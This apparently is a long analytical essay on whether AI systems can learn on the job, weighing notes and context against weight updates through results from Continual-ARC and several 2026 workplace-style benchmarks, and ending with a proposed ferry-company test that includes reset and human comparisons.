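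His most important argument is about compression. A key-value cache keeps growing as the model learns from more users, and he doesn't think that can continue. People compress their experience instead, and he thinks this helps them generalise. A model remembers its context roughly the way a few people can recall random tables of numbers years later, and he doesn't think that is the kind of memory to aim for.

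But written summaries compress experience too, so the argument also has to show that training keeps more useful information than a summary does. Sometimes it keeps less, as when the model that Tandon and colleagues updated while it read kept the gist of a text but lost the pass key. Patel's own figure for data efficiency also weakens his argument. If a model learns so little from each training example, a client's twelve corrected reports are poor training material, while a model can often use one correction in its context window straight away. Patel does say that models need to become much more efficient learners. His essay is therefore a better argument for research into weight updates than for using today's methods on one client's work.

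Parth Asawa, who leads *Continual Learning Bench*, sides with Patel even though a full context window did best in his own results. He told Snorkel AI that he expects learning in the weights to have the higher ceiling because managing context won't scale as well or be as stable, though he called this a bet.

### Byrnes's missing textbook

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that discussions like this one confuse two problems: losing track of information, which longer context windows and better notes can help with, and failing to build new knowledge. His examples of the latter kind of learning are AlphaZero, a program that became expert at board games by playing against itself, and a person who spends twenty years in a new career. In both cases, experience permanently changes the learner, and later learning builds on the change. He doesn't believe any system of notes could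 let a 15-year-old do the work of the 35-year-old expert she might become.

Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose a developer trains a language model from scratch on text that contains neither linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) nor anything that depends on it. The developer then puts several linear algebra textbooks in the context window and asks difficult questions that the books don't directly answer. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail.

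His reason is that a model produces each token in one forward pass, a single trip through its layers. To make sense of an eigenvector, it must first understand matrix multiplication, which requires understanding what a matrix is, and a pass has only so many layers in which to do these steps in order. For the next token, the model starts again at the first layer with the same weights. A human student reading the same books would change as she read, so a sentence that made no sense to her in January might be clear by March.

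The best reply in the comments is that the model can write things down. It can work out one step in its later layers, put the result into words, and process those words in its early layers on the next pass. Long written reasoning therefore allows far more sequential steps than the model has layers, and the stored keys and values for a good explanation might partly substitute for changed weights. Reinforcement learning could also teach the model to write explanations that work well for it.

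Byrnes answered that the model's notes are just more textbook pages, so if no textbook could explain eigenvectors to it in one pass, its own notes couldn't either. Both sides agreed about how the model works, including that results from late layers can reach early ones only as written tokens, but they disagreed about whether a few words can convey enough understanding. Nobody has run the experiment, and Byrnes offered his answer as a strong prediction.

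Another exchange matters more for on-the-job learning. A commenter pointed out that ten years ago the same argument would have seemed to rule out a model doing an eight-hour software task, which can involve finding its way around an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes replied that this isn't really learning, because someone who had read as much code as a model has, about two billion lines, could do the task by recombining what they already knew.

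That is a large concession, because most of what a new accountant learns about a client is also a recombination of familiar ideas. She already knows what a late receipt is and only has to learn which clients send them. If Byrnes is right, frozen weights would stop a model from building a new field of science but might matter much less for accounting work. He does expect trouble in large private codebases full of connected oddities that appear nowhere on the internet, and what METR's maintainers knew is closer to that kind of knowledge.

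Language models have also made some discoveries with frozen weights. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that they have reached new insights in mathematics, though a mathematician might learn a new area more efficiently.

### Twenty-five puzzles that keep coming back

Testing these arguments requires comparing notes and weight updates on the same tasks. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) builds such a test from the original ARC puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees examples of one grid of coloured cells turned into another and has to work out the rule, such as drawing diagonal lines from certain cells.

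The main sequence, or stream, has 25 rules and 200 puzzles. Each rule comes up eight times, always with a new grid, so it helps to save the rule but not the answer. About four rules are active at any time. A rule appears in a short burst and returns later, sometimes after more than a hundred other puzzles. New rules keep appearing until about halfway through.

The learner sees a label for the rule and an input grid. It can request up to eight demonstrations, which are solved examples of the same rule, and each adds one penalty point. It can also submit answers, and each wrong one adds a point, up to eight. If it never solves the puzzle, it receives the full 16 points. A learner that requests two demonstrations and submits one wrong answer before succeeding receives 3 points, or 19 per cent of the maximum.

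The label helps a system that keeps notes because it shows which rule has come back. A real assistant often has to work that out itself. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the agents that confused complete and incomplete requests failed to do this.

### The share learned

As in *Continual Learning Bench*, each system also does the whole stream with its memory wiped before every puzzle. Let U₀ be the average share of the budget that this reset version uses, and U the share that the learning version uses. Lenton and colleagues then calculate what perfect memory would use. It would pay the reset version's price the first time each rule appears and nothing on any return. With that figure as U*, the measure is:

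share learned = (U₀ − U) / (U₀ − U*)

Suppose the reset version uses 40 per cent of the budget on average, and first appearances use as much as later ones. A learner with perfect memory would need the budget for only 25 of the 200 puzzles, so it would use 5 per cent on average. A learner that uses 26 per cent has saved 14 percentage points out of a possible 35, so its share learned is 0.4. A learner that keeps nothing scores about zero, and one whose memory makes it worse scores below zero.

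This ceiling is fairer than the maximum in *Continual Learning Bench*, which assumed knowledge that no learner could have at the start. But it is a ceiling only for memory, so a system that also got better at rules it had never seen could in principle score above 1.

To separate those two abilities, Lenton and colleagues freeze the system after the stream and give it two tests of 100 puzzles. The familiar test has four new grids for each of the 25 rules. The unseen test has 100 rules that never appeared in the stream. For both, they report:

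saving = (U₀ − U) / U₀

The saving is measured as a share of what the reset version used, so it depends on how badly that version did. For example, going from 2 per cent of the budget to 1 per cent counts as a saving of half.

### What each kind of memory saved

Most experiments used two models, the small Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash. The systems with notes or trained weights ran in prime-agent, a publicly available harness. With "stored demonstrations", the software shows the model every example it has already bought for a rule. With "stored programs", the software also asks the model for a short program that follows the rule, checks the program against the examples, and runs it first whenever the rule comes up again. All figures are percentages.

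| Model | What it kept | Share learned in the stream | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on unseen rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Its own notes | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Qwen | Its own notes, with expert guidance | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| Qwen | GLM's notes and programs, with guidance for both | 29 | 34 | −5 |
| Qwen | Stored demonstrations | 31 | 37 | −1 |
| Qwen | Stored programs | 43 | 65 | 3 |
| Qwen | Trained weights | 43 | 57 | 29 |
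| GLM | Its own notes | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM | Its own notes, with expert guidance | 62 | 74 | 7 |
| GLM | Stored demonstrations | 41 | 44 | −2 |
| GLM | Stored programs | 68 | 81 | 5 |

On familiar rules, stored programs did at least as well as trained weights. In absolute terms they did better, since Qwen used 22 per cent of the budget with its programs and 36 per cent with its trained weights. On unseen rules, only the trained weights produced a clear saving, of 29 per cent (95 per cent interval 23 to 35). The interval for stored programs was −2 to 9.

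A program for one rule can't solve another, so there was no reason to expect the stored programs to help with unseen rules. Notes could have helped, because the familiar and unseen rules share many basic operations, such as shifting an object or filling in cells, which an agent could have recorded. Lenton and colleagues asked GLM to keep a library of small reusable functions. It produced 75, but only one was used by more than one program, and 21 contained a whole solution. When they gave GLM a ready-made library of the right functions, it used them in fewer than one puzzle in ten and saved nothing.

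GLM's plain notes are a partial exception. Over three runs and many repeats of the tests, they saved 25 per cent on familiar rules and 8 per cent (interval 3 to 12) on unseen ones. So a stronger model may get some general benefit from its own notes, though the benefit was small in this experiment.

### Why so many notes went unused

Qwen and GLM surprisingly saved less with their own notes than with a simple store of old examples. In GLM's case, this was largely due to the harness. GLM had written down a rule for each of the 25 tasks, but prime-agent showed it at most six notes at the start of a puzzle and chose them without information about which rule was coming. When a rule with a saved note came back, the note was on the list only 40 out of 154 times. GLM used 11 per cent of the budget on puzzles where the note was listed and 24 per cent on the rest.

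GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model, had a different problem in the same harness. The harness deletes notes at the end of a session unless the model marks them as permanent, and Luna never did so in 600 sessions. Two other harnesses also saved nothing measurable with Luna. One filled its memory with general advice, and the other never moved a lesson into the file read in later sessions.

Expert guidance fixed most of this. Under this guidance, the agent had to write a program for each rule, check it, store it under the rule's label and look for it next time. Luna at high effort then saved 62 to 72 per cent on familiar rules in all three harnesses, but the guidance didn't reliably help with unseen rules. The agent could already remember things, but neither the models nor the standard instructions made good use of that ability. An employer could write similar guidance if somebody already knows what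 is worth storing.

### What the trained weights had learned

Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen with a method called DAgger. Qwen played a puzzle in the harness, and GLM, which had a page of advice on how to play, wrote what it would have done at each point Qwen reached. Training then adjusted a set of LoRA weights to make Qwen's replies more like GLM's. The team ran this training after almost every puzzle, always on all the puzzles so far, which probably explains why Qwen showed no measurable forgetting.

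Part of the improvement came from learning to operate the harness. Untrained Qwen solved 31 of the 100 unseen puzzles in a simple loop without tools, but only 18 in prime-agent, often because it failed to write its move in a form the software could read. After training, it solved between 47 and 52. Measured against the simple loop, the saving on unseen rules is a little under a fifth instead of 29 per cent, based on the paper's budget figures. The trained model still beat the untrained one in either setting, so it also got better at solving puzzles. Untrained Qwen also improved when given the page of advice, but solved only 22 to 33.

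The method needs a stronger teacher model. When Lenton and colleagues tried to train Qwen from the results of its own games, it stalled after a few early wins. They also tried self-distillation with GLM's moves as the extra information, but Qwen often treated a suggested move as one it had already made, and it ended up playing worse than before. A developer with a leading model has no stronger model to copy, and neither does a company that wants to teach its assistant something only its own staff know.

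Puzzles also differ from most jobs in that every answer is right or wrong and feedback comes at once. Lenton and colleagues chose them because they need little outside knowledge, which makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out most of what a worker learns about a client. The puzzles came from the easiest of the three ARC sets. Qwen went through the stream only once at each number of users, so the margins don't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

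The results for several users partly support Patel. With two users, each with their own 25 rules, the saving on unseen rules rose to 40 per cent. With four users it was 39 per cent, but it reached 46 per cent when the researchers retrained Qwen from scratch on all four users' material. Experience with other people's puzzles made the model better at new ones, and Patel hopes companies will get the same benefit from deployment.

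### The same lessons as text and as training

Lenton and colleagues tested whether the gap on unseen rules arose because Qwen never properly read GLM's notes. They put all 71 of GLM's saved files, about 89,000 tokens, into every prompt. The saving on familiar rules rose from 34 to 64 per cent, about the same as with trained weights, but the saving on unseen rules was 2 per cent, indistinguishable from zero. They also had GLM write Qwen a letter with whatever advice would help most on future puzzles, including unseen ones. With the letter in every prompt, Qwen saved 25 per cent on familiar rules and did slightly worse than its reset version on unseen ones.

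This rules out bad retrieval as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that the same material generalises better from the weights. The files held finished programs and some notes. The training used about 21,000 of GLM's replies, each with its reasoning, written for situations Qwen had got into. They came to 21 million tokens, 162 times Qwen's context window in these runs. The weights therefore received far more teaching than the files provided, which may be their real advantage here. This fits Patel's point that a window can't hold everything.

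Models can generalise better from text in the context window than from finetuning on the same material. Andrew Lampinen, who wrote *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, and his colleagues tested this in 2025 with invented facts that the models couldn't have met in their original training. They gave a model the facts either in its context window or through finetuning, then asked questions that required an inference. Overall, the models drew several kinds of inference more flexibly from the window. The simplest kind is reversal. A model finetuned on "A is the parent of B" may fail when asked who B's parent is, but it can usually answer when the sentence is in its window. There were exceptions, and finetuned models sometimes managed reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge.

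Finetuning worked better when the training material included inferences that a model had drawn with the facts in its context window. Self-distillation also relies on the advantage of having the facts in context. A model might therefore first understand a lesson in context and then store it in its weights.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* considers this combination as one way forward. A system would write notes, retrieve them when needed and gradually train the useful ones into the model. The paper also points out that training the weights still requires choosing what to keep, because nobody can train a model on every conversation, just as nobody can fit every note into its context window. Lenton and colleagues similarly expect harnesses to store fewer files and do more to train the model inside them.

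### Which gains text can replace

Notes can already replace weight changes for storing context, such as a fact about a client or a procedure for one recurring job. These work as well in a file as in the weights, provided the harness retrieves them at the right moment, and somebody can correct the file when the client changes. The results on the familiar puzzles are good evidence for this because they compare both methods on the same test.

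How well feedback works without weight changes depends on whether someone can put the reason for it into words. With fixed weights, the models that Cheng and colleagues tested did far better when given an explanation and working code than when given only the correct answer. *Continual-ARC* adds little here because its only feedback is "correct" or "incorrect". Some reasons are harder to write down, such as an editor's sense of what makes an opening dull. An assistant could keep twenty of her corrected drafts in its context window or train on them, but none of these experiments compares the two.

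The evidence that notes and long contexts can replace weight changes is weakest for skill. Training made Qwen better at new puzzles, but notes didn't, even when it was given a good teacher's complete files. But GLM, with fixed weights and an empty memory, solved more than 90 of the 100 unseen puzzles, while trained Qwen solved about half. An employer who wants a more skilful assistant may therefore do better to wait for a stronger model than to train the current one, which is close to Lambert's position. Waiting won't help with a skill so specific to one workplace that no developer would train for it, such as sensing when a certain client's figures look wrong.

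## Test sequences modelled on real projects

Several tests from 2026 use tasks such as keeping an old chip design in service or arranging a loan, which are more like a job than the puzzles in *Continual-ARC*. Their scores don't all measure the same thing. A system that does well on its tenth linked assignment has sustained its performance, but it might have done just as well without the first nine. Showing improvement requires comparing the same system with and without its past experience, which is the comparison Asawa and colleagues used to define gain.

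### Five assignments for one chip team

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, covers the widest range of work. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 "ladders" for 89 professional roles. Each ladder has five assignments, or levels, and a system must pass one level to reach the next. The system works with simulated email, chat and file storage, and its changes persist for the rest of the ladder.

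One ladder is about a team whose chip uses an old version of Ibex, an open-source processor core. Newer versions fix bugs and security flaws. At level one, the team lead asks what upgrading would involve. The system has to list every change to the core's interface, work out which fixes affect the team's chip, and email a workbook with a short note.

At level two, the firmware lead asks on Slack whether to trust the chip's count of completed instructions. The system goes back to its list of fixes, runs a test program on a simulation of the core, and explains each wrong reading. The team then decides to keep the old core and patch it. One fix depends on a signal the old core lacks, and the system should have found this at level one. At level three, it therefore has to adapt that fix and rerun the level-two tests before and after patching.

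At level four, a security architect wants to know which security fixes matter, and the earlier patches must keep working. At level five, the system must list the known faults in two chips the company has already sold. One of the chips has an even older core, which the system has not seen before and must run through tests from levels two and four.

This ladder is a convincing picture of how work on a project builds up both context (the list of fixes) and skill (knowing how to run the simulation). A separate AI agent checks each submission against the specialists' list of requirements, and the system must meet all of them. The lists for this ladder grow from 25 requirements at level one to 36 at level five.

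The best of 17 systems, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of all levels and finished 23.3 per cent of the ladders. It passed level one on 86 per cent of ladders and level two on 57 per cent. Later levels have more requirements, and a level the system never reached counts as failed, so the decline doesn't show that the system was getting worse.

The median system passed level two on 55 per cent of the ladders where it had passed level one, and level five on 80 per cent of those where it had passed level four. This rise isn't good evidence of learning, because by level five only the ladders that suited the system were left.

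### Success on the second try

The 47.7 per cent figure comes from a run in which systems could revise a failed submission once, after feedback that named the category of requirement they had missed. In another full run, they had one try and no feedback. The median difference between the two runs was 5.3 percentage points.

That difference reflects repair of the current piece of work, not carried-over learning. Suppose a system explains the instruction counter badly at level two, then corrects its answer after reading the feedback. It would show carried-over learning if, because of that earlier mistake, it checked the older core's counter properly on its first try at level five.

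A second try helps even a system that learns nothing. A hypothetical system with a 60 per cent chance of passing any level on each try would have an 84 per cent chance with two tries. Because each level opens the next, its share of all levels passed would rise from 28 to 61 per cent. The real gains were much smaller, so most failures were probably not due to bad luck. On first levels, which every system reached, the median system failed 45 per cent of the time with one try, and the median improvement in the run with a second try was only 5.8 points. The CLE Team did not test a second try without feedback, so the effect of the feedback alone is unknown.

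The team also did not run a stateless control, in which a tester would reset the harness before each ladder. The paper describes that as a separate experiment. Every system kept its memory through all 120 ladders in both runs, so the results measure sustained performance. They also don't explain why the Hermes-Agent harness averaged 28.2 per cent with six models while the OpenClaw harness averaged 16.8 per cent with the same six. Hermes-Agent may have a better memory, or it may just be better at running tools.

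The exam already lets a tester start a system partway up a ladder, with files prepared from the earlier levels, which would allow a sharper test. If a system that had climbed to level four did better there than a fresh copy with equally good files, it would have learned something that the files didn't contain. The main results don't include this comparison because they all come from runs that start at level one.

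### Machine-learning research with and without a past

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (November 2026) includes a reset control. Its agents build small prediction models in streams of three to five related tasks, with 30 minutes for each task. One stream uses data from electricity transformers, recorded hourly in some tasks and every 15 minutes in others. An agent that has learned to look for a daily cycle in the hourly data can do the same in the 15-minute data, as long as it notices that a day now has 96 readings instead of 24.

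The persistent agent keeps the same session and folder across tasks, while the reset agent starts each task with a new session and an empty folder. Both can submit several solutions before choosing one, and neither sees the scores on the hidden test data.

To measure how early good solutions appear, the researchers track the best score so far and average it over the time budget:

U = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ R(t) dt

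B is the time budget, and R(t) is the best hidden-test score among the solutions submitted by time t, on a scale from 0 to 1. R is zero until the first working solution. The researchers subtract the reset agent's U from the persistent agent's and multiply by 100.

Suppose a persistent agent submits a solution worth 0.80 after 6 minutes and never improves on it. A reset agent reaches 0.80 after 15 minutes and 0.82 after 24. The persistent agent's U is 0.80 × 24/30, or 0.64. The reset agent's U is (0.80 × 9 + 0.82 × 6)/30, or about 0.40. The persistent agent leads by 24 points on this measure, although its final solution is slightly worse.

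The real results had much the same shape:

| Agent's model | Minutes to first working solution, with past / reset | Gain in U | Gain in final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.5 / 18.7 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7 / 16.3 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.7 / 11.1 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 / 8.5 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4 / 9.2 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

The persistent agents' best solutions led by an average of 24.0 points a quarter of the way through the time budget, 15.7 points halfway through, and 1.2 points at the deadline. The final lead depends on Sonnet, since the other four averaged slightly below zero. Sonnet's gain in final score came largely from a single stream of equation-finding tasks.

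The gains for Kimi and Sonnet are large enough to be convincing. The smaller gains are less certain because the researchers ran most comparisons only once. When they repeated the GPT-5.6 Sol comparison three times, its gain in U varied by up to 7 points, which is more than the gain itself.

Most of the benefit came from getting started sooner. When the researchers left out the wait for the first working solution, only Sonnet kept a clear advantage, and that disappeared once they also subtracted the quality of the first solution. So the persistent agents started ahead but didn't go on to make better improvements. Some of what they learned may have been how to submit work, since Sonnet made 71 failed submissions without its history and 15 with it.

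The researchers also tested whether the content of the lessons mattered. They started every task in a fresh session and gave the agent cards that summarized earlier experiments, either from the same stream or from an unrelated one. Compared with unrelated cards, relevant ones raised the first solution's score by 2.6 to 5.9 points for three of four models, but lowered U for the same three. For the fourth, Sonnet, relevant cards lowered the first solution's score and raised U. In one case, a very specific card kept Sonnet on a weaker type of model.

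### Whether faster work counts as improvement

Much of what people gain from experience is speed, as with the car-glass workers and METR's maintainers. An agent that does equally good work sooner has therefore gained something employers value in people, but it is usually worth less in an agent because a model's time is cheap. In *Continual Learning Exam*, Claude Code with Opus 5 cost about $12 per hour of work. Saving time would matter more if a client were waiting or each experiment tied up expensive equipment.

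The reset agents could catch up partly because the task gave them data from which they could rediscover the daily cycle, given enough time. An assistant can't learn from a client's sales figures that the client's board stops reading after page one. On a job that depends on such knowledge, a newcomer who works longer may never match an experienced colleague, so a test built on data analysis probably understates the value of experience there. Surgeons also had lower patient death rates at their usual hospitals, a gain in quality that extra time might not replace.

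### Projects in which the facts change

*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 11 real projects, rebuilt with the help of 13 specialists. They include a legal contract, a drug-safety report and a home redesign. Each project has 6 to 21 subtasks, and the system works on its own earlier files throughout. Nearly two thirds of the source files arrive after the project starts, along with comments from simulated clients and reviewers.

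In one project, the system prepares a refinancing for a digital infrastructure company. It examines the company's earnings, permits, equipment and taxes, turns the findings into loan terms, and builds a financial model from them. Lenders then ask questions about the documents the system sent them. If it found an unresolved permit problem early on, that problem must still appear in the papers for signing.

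Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score for the final package of files, 65.0 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 63.7. Opus scored at least 90 on half of the 150 subtasks. All seven systems scored 11 to 19 points lower on the final package than on the subtasks. The final score also covers whether the files agree with each other and whether the client could use them, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the work got worse.

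The individual failures are more informative about learning, because they show that a system can remember a correction and still not act on it everywhere it applies. In a financial review, new feedback corrected a planned payment from about 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. GLM 5.2 recorded the right figure in its change note but left the old one in the schedule that fed its calculations. In an audit, all seven systems dealt with the reviewer's comments directly, but only four passed the check on carrying the changes through to other affected work.

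Opus also repaired one of its own mistakes. In a fraud investigation, it failed to submit a workbook of transactions and scored zero on that subtask. During the next subtask, it noticed the workbook was missing and rebuilt it, with 3,327 rows, so that later analysis could refer to it. It finished that project with 84.1, the highest score of any system.

Liu and colleagues kept each system's session going throughout and reported no comparison run in which the session was reset. The scores therefore measure how well a system can keep a project coherent. To find out how much its experience helped, a tester could clear the session halfway through, leave the files in place, and measure how much worse the system did on the remaining work.

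### A newcomer's second day

*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trainee-Bench, which places an agent in a simulated office as a trainee. The agent gets two to six tasks in a day, such as checking transactions, attending a meeting at a set time or planning an advertising campaign. The instructions leave out important information, so the agent has to search files or ask simulated colleagues for it. The best model in the main results, GLM-5, completed 45 per cent of its tasks.

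A separate experiment adds a second day with the same kinds of task in the same order but with new names, files and figures. After the first day, the agent learns which steps it missed and writes lessons for itself. These are average scores for completed steps, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Tasks | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | Easy | 0.61 | 0.50 |
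| GPT-4o | Hard | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | All | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Easy | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Hard | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Both agents did slightly worse after a day's experience. Fu and colleagues think this is because the agents learned about the steps they had missed on the first day, then failed at different steps on the second. On easy tasks they had made few mistakes to learn from, and those few lessons may have misled them.

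The comparison is weaker than one with a stateless control, since an agent with no memory might also have scored lower on the second day's tasks. DeepSeek-R1's overall score on day two is also higher than its scores on both the easy and the hard tasks, which an ordinary average can't produce. The experiment is a reason to check whether memory does harm, but both models are old, so it provides little evidence about current systems.

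Help from people made a much bigger difference. On a set of hard tasks, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.24 to 0.83 as people gave it increasingly detailed hints. The people writing the hints knew how to do the tasks, so GPT-4o's situation resembled that of a new employee whose manager explains the job well.

*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a longer period, with 934 small office-computing questions over 44 working days. It compares models with the added learning system to the same models without it. In the 30-day part, Kimi K2.5 averaged 21.4 per cent without the system, 28.3 per cent when it could save skills, and 40.6 per cent when training also updated its weights. Many of the saved lessons were house rules, such as making a backup before changing a file.

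That part gets harder as the days pass. Accuracy often exceeded 50 per cent in the first ten days, but by the end most systems, including those that were learning, had fallen below 30 per cent. The comparison shows that the learning systems did learn, although their scores alone could suggest otherwise. However, Xia and colleagues wrote both the questions and the learning system, and the tasks are much smaller than a professional assignment.

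### Code that gets harder to change

An agent's earlier work can also make its later work harder. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents write a program and then extend it as the requirements grow. The benchmark has 36 problems, with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later stages require support for other programming languages, searches by code structure and automatic fixes. An agent that designed its first version only for Python may have to rewrite much of the program to add these features.

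The agent starts each stage in a new session, and only the code carries over from the previous stage. The agent doesn't see the tests used to grade its work.

Orlanski and colleagues measure the damage with a quantity they call erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated:

mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

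Complexity here is roughly the number of separate paths through a function. A function with complexity 25 and 100 lines has a mass of 250. Ten functions with complexity 4 and 16 lines have a mass of 16 each, or 160 together. A program made of these eleven functions has an erosion of 250/410, or 61 per cent.

Erosion rose in 77 per cent of runs. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8 per cent of stages, and no agent got through a whole problem without a failure. The tests at each stage include all the earlier ones, so one early bug can make later stages fail too. When the researchers left out the earlier tests, the GPT-5.5 agent passed 28.1 per cent of stages. Asking agents for good-quality code made their initial code cleaner but did not slow the decline.

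The researchers also measured 473 open-source Python projects written by people. The agents' code was twice as eroded, and the human projects deteriorated less often and by less. The comparison is useful, but the people were doing different work, often had years to tidy their code, and could remember why they had written it that way.

The test has no control to show how much an agent's earlier choices hurt its later work. Orlanski and colleagues never replace the agent's code with a good solution, because that would remove the consequences they want to study. Running the later stages a second time from good code would provide the comparison.

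### How the tests compare

| Test | Length | What carries over | Feedback | Reset control | Drift | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual Learning Exam | 120 ladders of 5 levels | Memory throughout; files and app data within a ladder | Category of failure, in one of two runs | No | Not tested separately | None reported |
| Continual AutoResearch | 3–5 tasks of 30 minutes | Session, code and files | Results on practice data | Yes | In some streams | None reported |
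| DeliverBench | 6–21 subtasks | Session and files | Simulated clients and reviewers | None reported | Yes, through corrections and new decisions | None reported |
| Trainee-Bench | 2 simulated days | The agent's lessons | List of missed steps | No, only day 1 against day 2 | No, only new details | None reported |
| SlopCodeBench | 3–8 stages | Code only | None from the hidden tests | No | New requirements; old ones still apply | 473 human projects, doing different work |
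| MetaClaw's test | 44 simulated days | Saved skills, and weights in one version | Result of the previous question | Yes, without the learning system | Rules change through feedback | None reported |

The tests with the most realistic professional work have no reset control. Those with one use short questions or data analysis, so nobody has yet shown how much a system's experience helps it on work like the chip team's five assignments.

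None of the tests has people do the same sequence, either. A verification engineer might do level five far better for having done the first four, or might do nearly as well without them, given a good set of files. Without knowing how much people gain from the earlier levels, it's hard to say whether a system that gained five points had learned a little or almost everything there was to learn.

The sequences are also short. DeliverBench's slowest system averaged ten and a half hours per project, although the original projects took weeks or months. A simulated day in *MetaClaw* has at most 42 questions. Most of the human improvement that economists have measured took months, and these tests can't show whether an AI system would keep improving for that long or whether its old notes would start to make its work worse.

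Checklists and simulated clients leave out some of the hardest things to learn. A specialist can write "the report and the workbook must agree" as a checklist item, but an editor who can't explain why an opening is dull can't turn that judgement into a checklist item. A simulated client has only the unstated preferences its designers gave it.

It also remains unclear whether finishing one project makes a system better at the next. *Continual Learning Exam* lets memory carry over from ladder to ladder, but it has no control, so it can't separate the effect of that memory from the difficulty of the next ladder. *Continual-ARC* froze each system after its puzzles and tested it on new rules. None of these job-like tests does the same with a new client or an unfamiliar project.

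## Building a learning test into a battery for generality

The most realistic project tests have no reset control, and none has people do the same sequence of tasks. A tester could build a test with both a reset control and a human comparison, and add it to a battery. Most of the money would go to paying people, because running the AI systems is fairly cheap.

### Forty jobs for a ferry company

Suppose the tester invents a ferry company with four routes and writes forty small office jobs for it. In one, the system turns a week of ticket and sailing records into a traffic summary. In others, it checks refunds, answers a complaint or drafts a page for the board. Each job comes with the files it needs, so a competent newcomer could do it reasonably well.

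The company also has twelve unwritten conventions. For example, its week runs from Thursday to Wednesday. A school party appears in the ticket file as one ticket, but the company counts every child. A sailing is late if it leaves more than 15 minutes behind schedule. Each convention comes up in about thirteen jobs, so a system that works one out can use it again. Each convention needs several equally sensible alternatives, so that a system has to learn it and can't just guess.

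After each job, a simulated reviewer points out any convention the system broke. For six of the conventions, the reviewer gives only the correct figure or wording. For the other six, the reviewer also explains why it is correct. Comparing the two groups would show how much explanations help, which the studies of human workers couldn't isolate. Just before job 25, an email announces that sailings now count as late after ten minutes. The other eleven conventions stay the same, so the system has to replace what it learned about lateness and keep following the rest.

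### What earns points

Each job has ten checks worth ten points each. Six cover ordinary competence, such as adding up the figures correctly, and four depend on the conventions. Only the first submission is scored, though the system may correct its work after reading the comments, which might help it on later jobs. The system loses two points for each question it asks the reviewer. Without this penalty, a system that forgets the conventions could make up for it by asking on every job which day the week starts.

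A newcomer that does all the ordinary work and guesses one convention correctly scores 70, while a system that knows the company scores 100, so experience can add at most 30 points to this newcomer's score on a job. The most it can add on average is somewhat less, because no system knows the conventions on the first job. The tester should also report jobs 25 to 28 separately, because a system that handles the policy change badly might recover by job 40, and the lapse would then barely lower its average.

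When a system repeats a mistake the reviewer has already corrected, the tester needs to find out why. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes checking whether the memory still holds the lesson, whether the system can retrieve it, whether the system uses it, and whether using it improves the result. The last check can fail even when the other three pass. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had models play newly invented text games several times. In one game, an agent learned which rooms were safe for which guests, but it didn't plan ahead and left a later guest with nowhere safe to stay.

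### Four comparisons

Comparing the same system's performance with and without its experience from earlier jobs measures the gain, and rules out starting ability and easy jobs as explanations. But the tester has deliberately withheld twelve facts that a real client might have supplied on the first day, so a large gain could just mean that the test simulates a badly organised client.

A written handover deals with this. After job 30, the tester gives a fresh copy of the system a few pages listing all twelve conventions and the policy change, and both the fresh and the experienced copy do the last ten jobs. If the fresh copy does as well, the client could have had the same benefit at the start by writing things down. If the experienced copy does better, it has learned something that the list leaves out, such as how to recognise a school party that the ticket clerk forgot to label. If the fresh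 copy does better, the experienced copy missed some of what there was to learn. The tester has to write the handover, because a system that keeps poor notes would write a poor one, and its experienced copy would then look good by comparison.

Neither comparison shows whether the system has become better at this kind of work in general. To test that, the experienced system and a fresh copy each do ten jobs for an invented bus company with its own conventions. An advantage on the first job would have to come from something more general than facts about ferries, such as a habit of checking what each row in a file stands for before adding up the rows. The transfer test also catches harm, for instance if the experienced system wrongly assumes that the bus company's week starts on a Thursday. Lenton and colleagues stopped their systems from learning during the equivalent test. A tester who later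 let both copies keep learning could also see whether the experienced one adapts faster.

The last comparison is with people doing the same forty jobs, because without them it's hard to tell whether a gain of 5 points is most of what anyone could learn or hardly any of it. Li and colleagues also had people play their games, and measured learning as the average score on the last two or three attempts minus the average on the first two or three. The top five human players, ranked by peak score, improved by an average of 17.1 points out of 100. Five of the eleven models improved by more, led by Qwen 3.8 Max with 25.2. The highest human peak was 84.3, against 80.1 for the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, but choosing the players by their peaks favours them on that measure. So the leading models seem to learn these games about as well as good human players do, at least over five or ten attempts.

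### Keeping the conventions private

Leaking an ordinary test into a model's training data raises the model's score, but leaking this one would raise the scores both with and without experience. A system that already knew about the Thursday week and the school parties would score close to 100 either way, show almost no gain, and look like a poor learner. A developer could also raise the gain by tuning a harness to look for only these twelve conventions.

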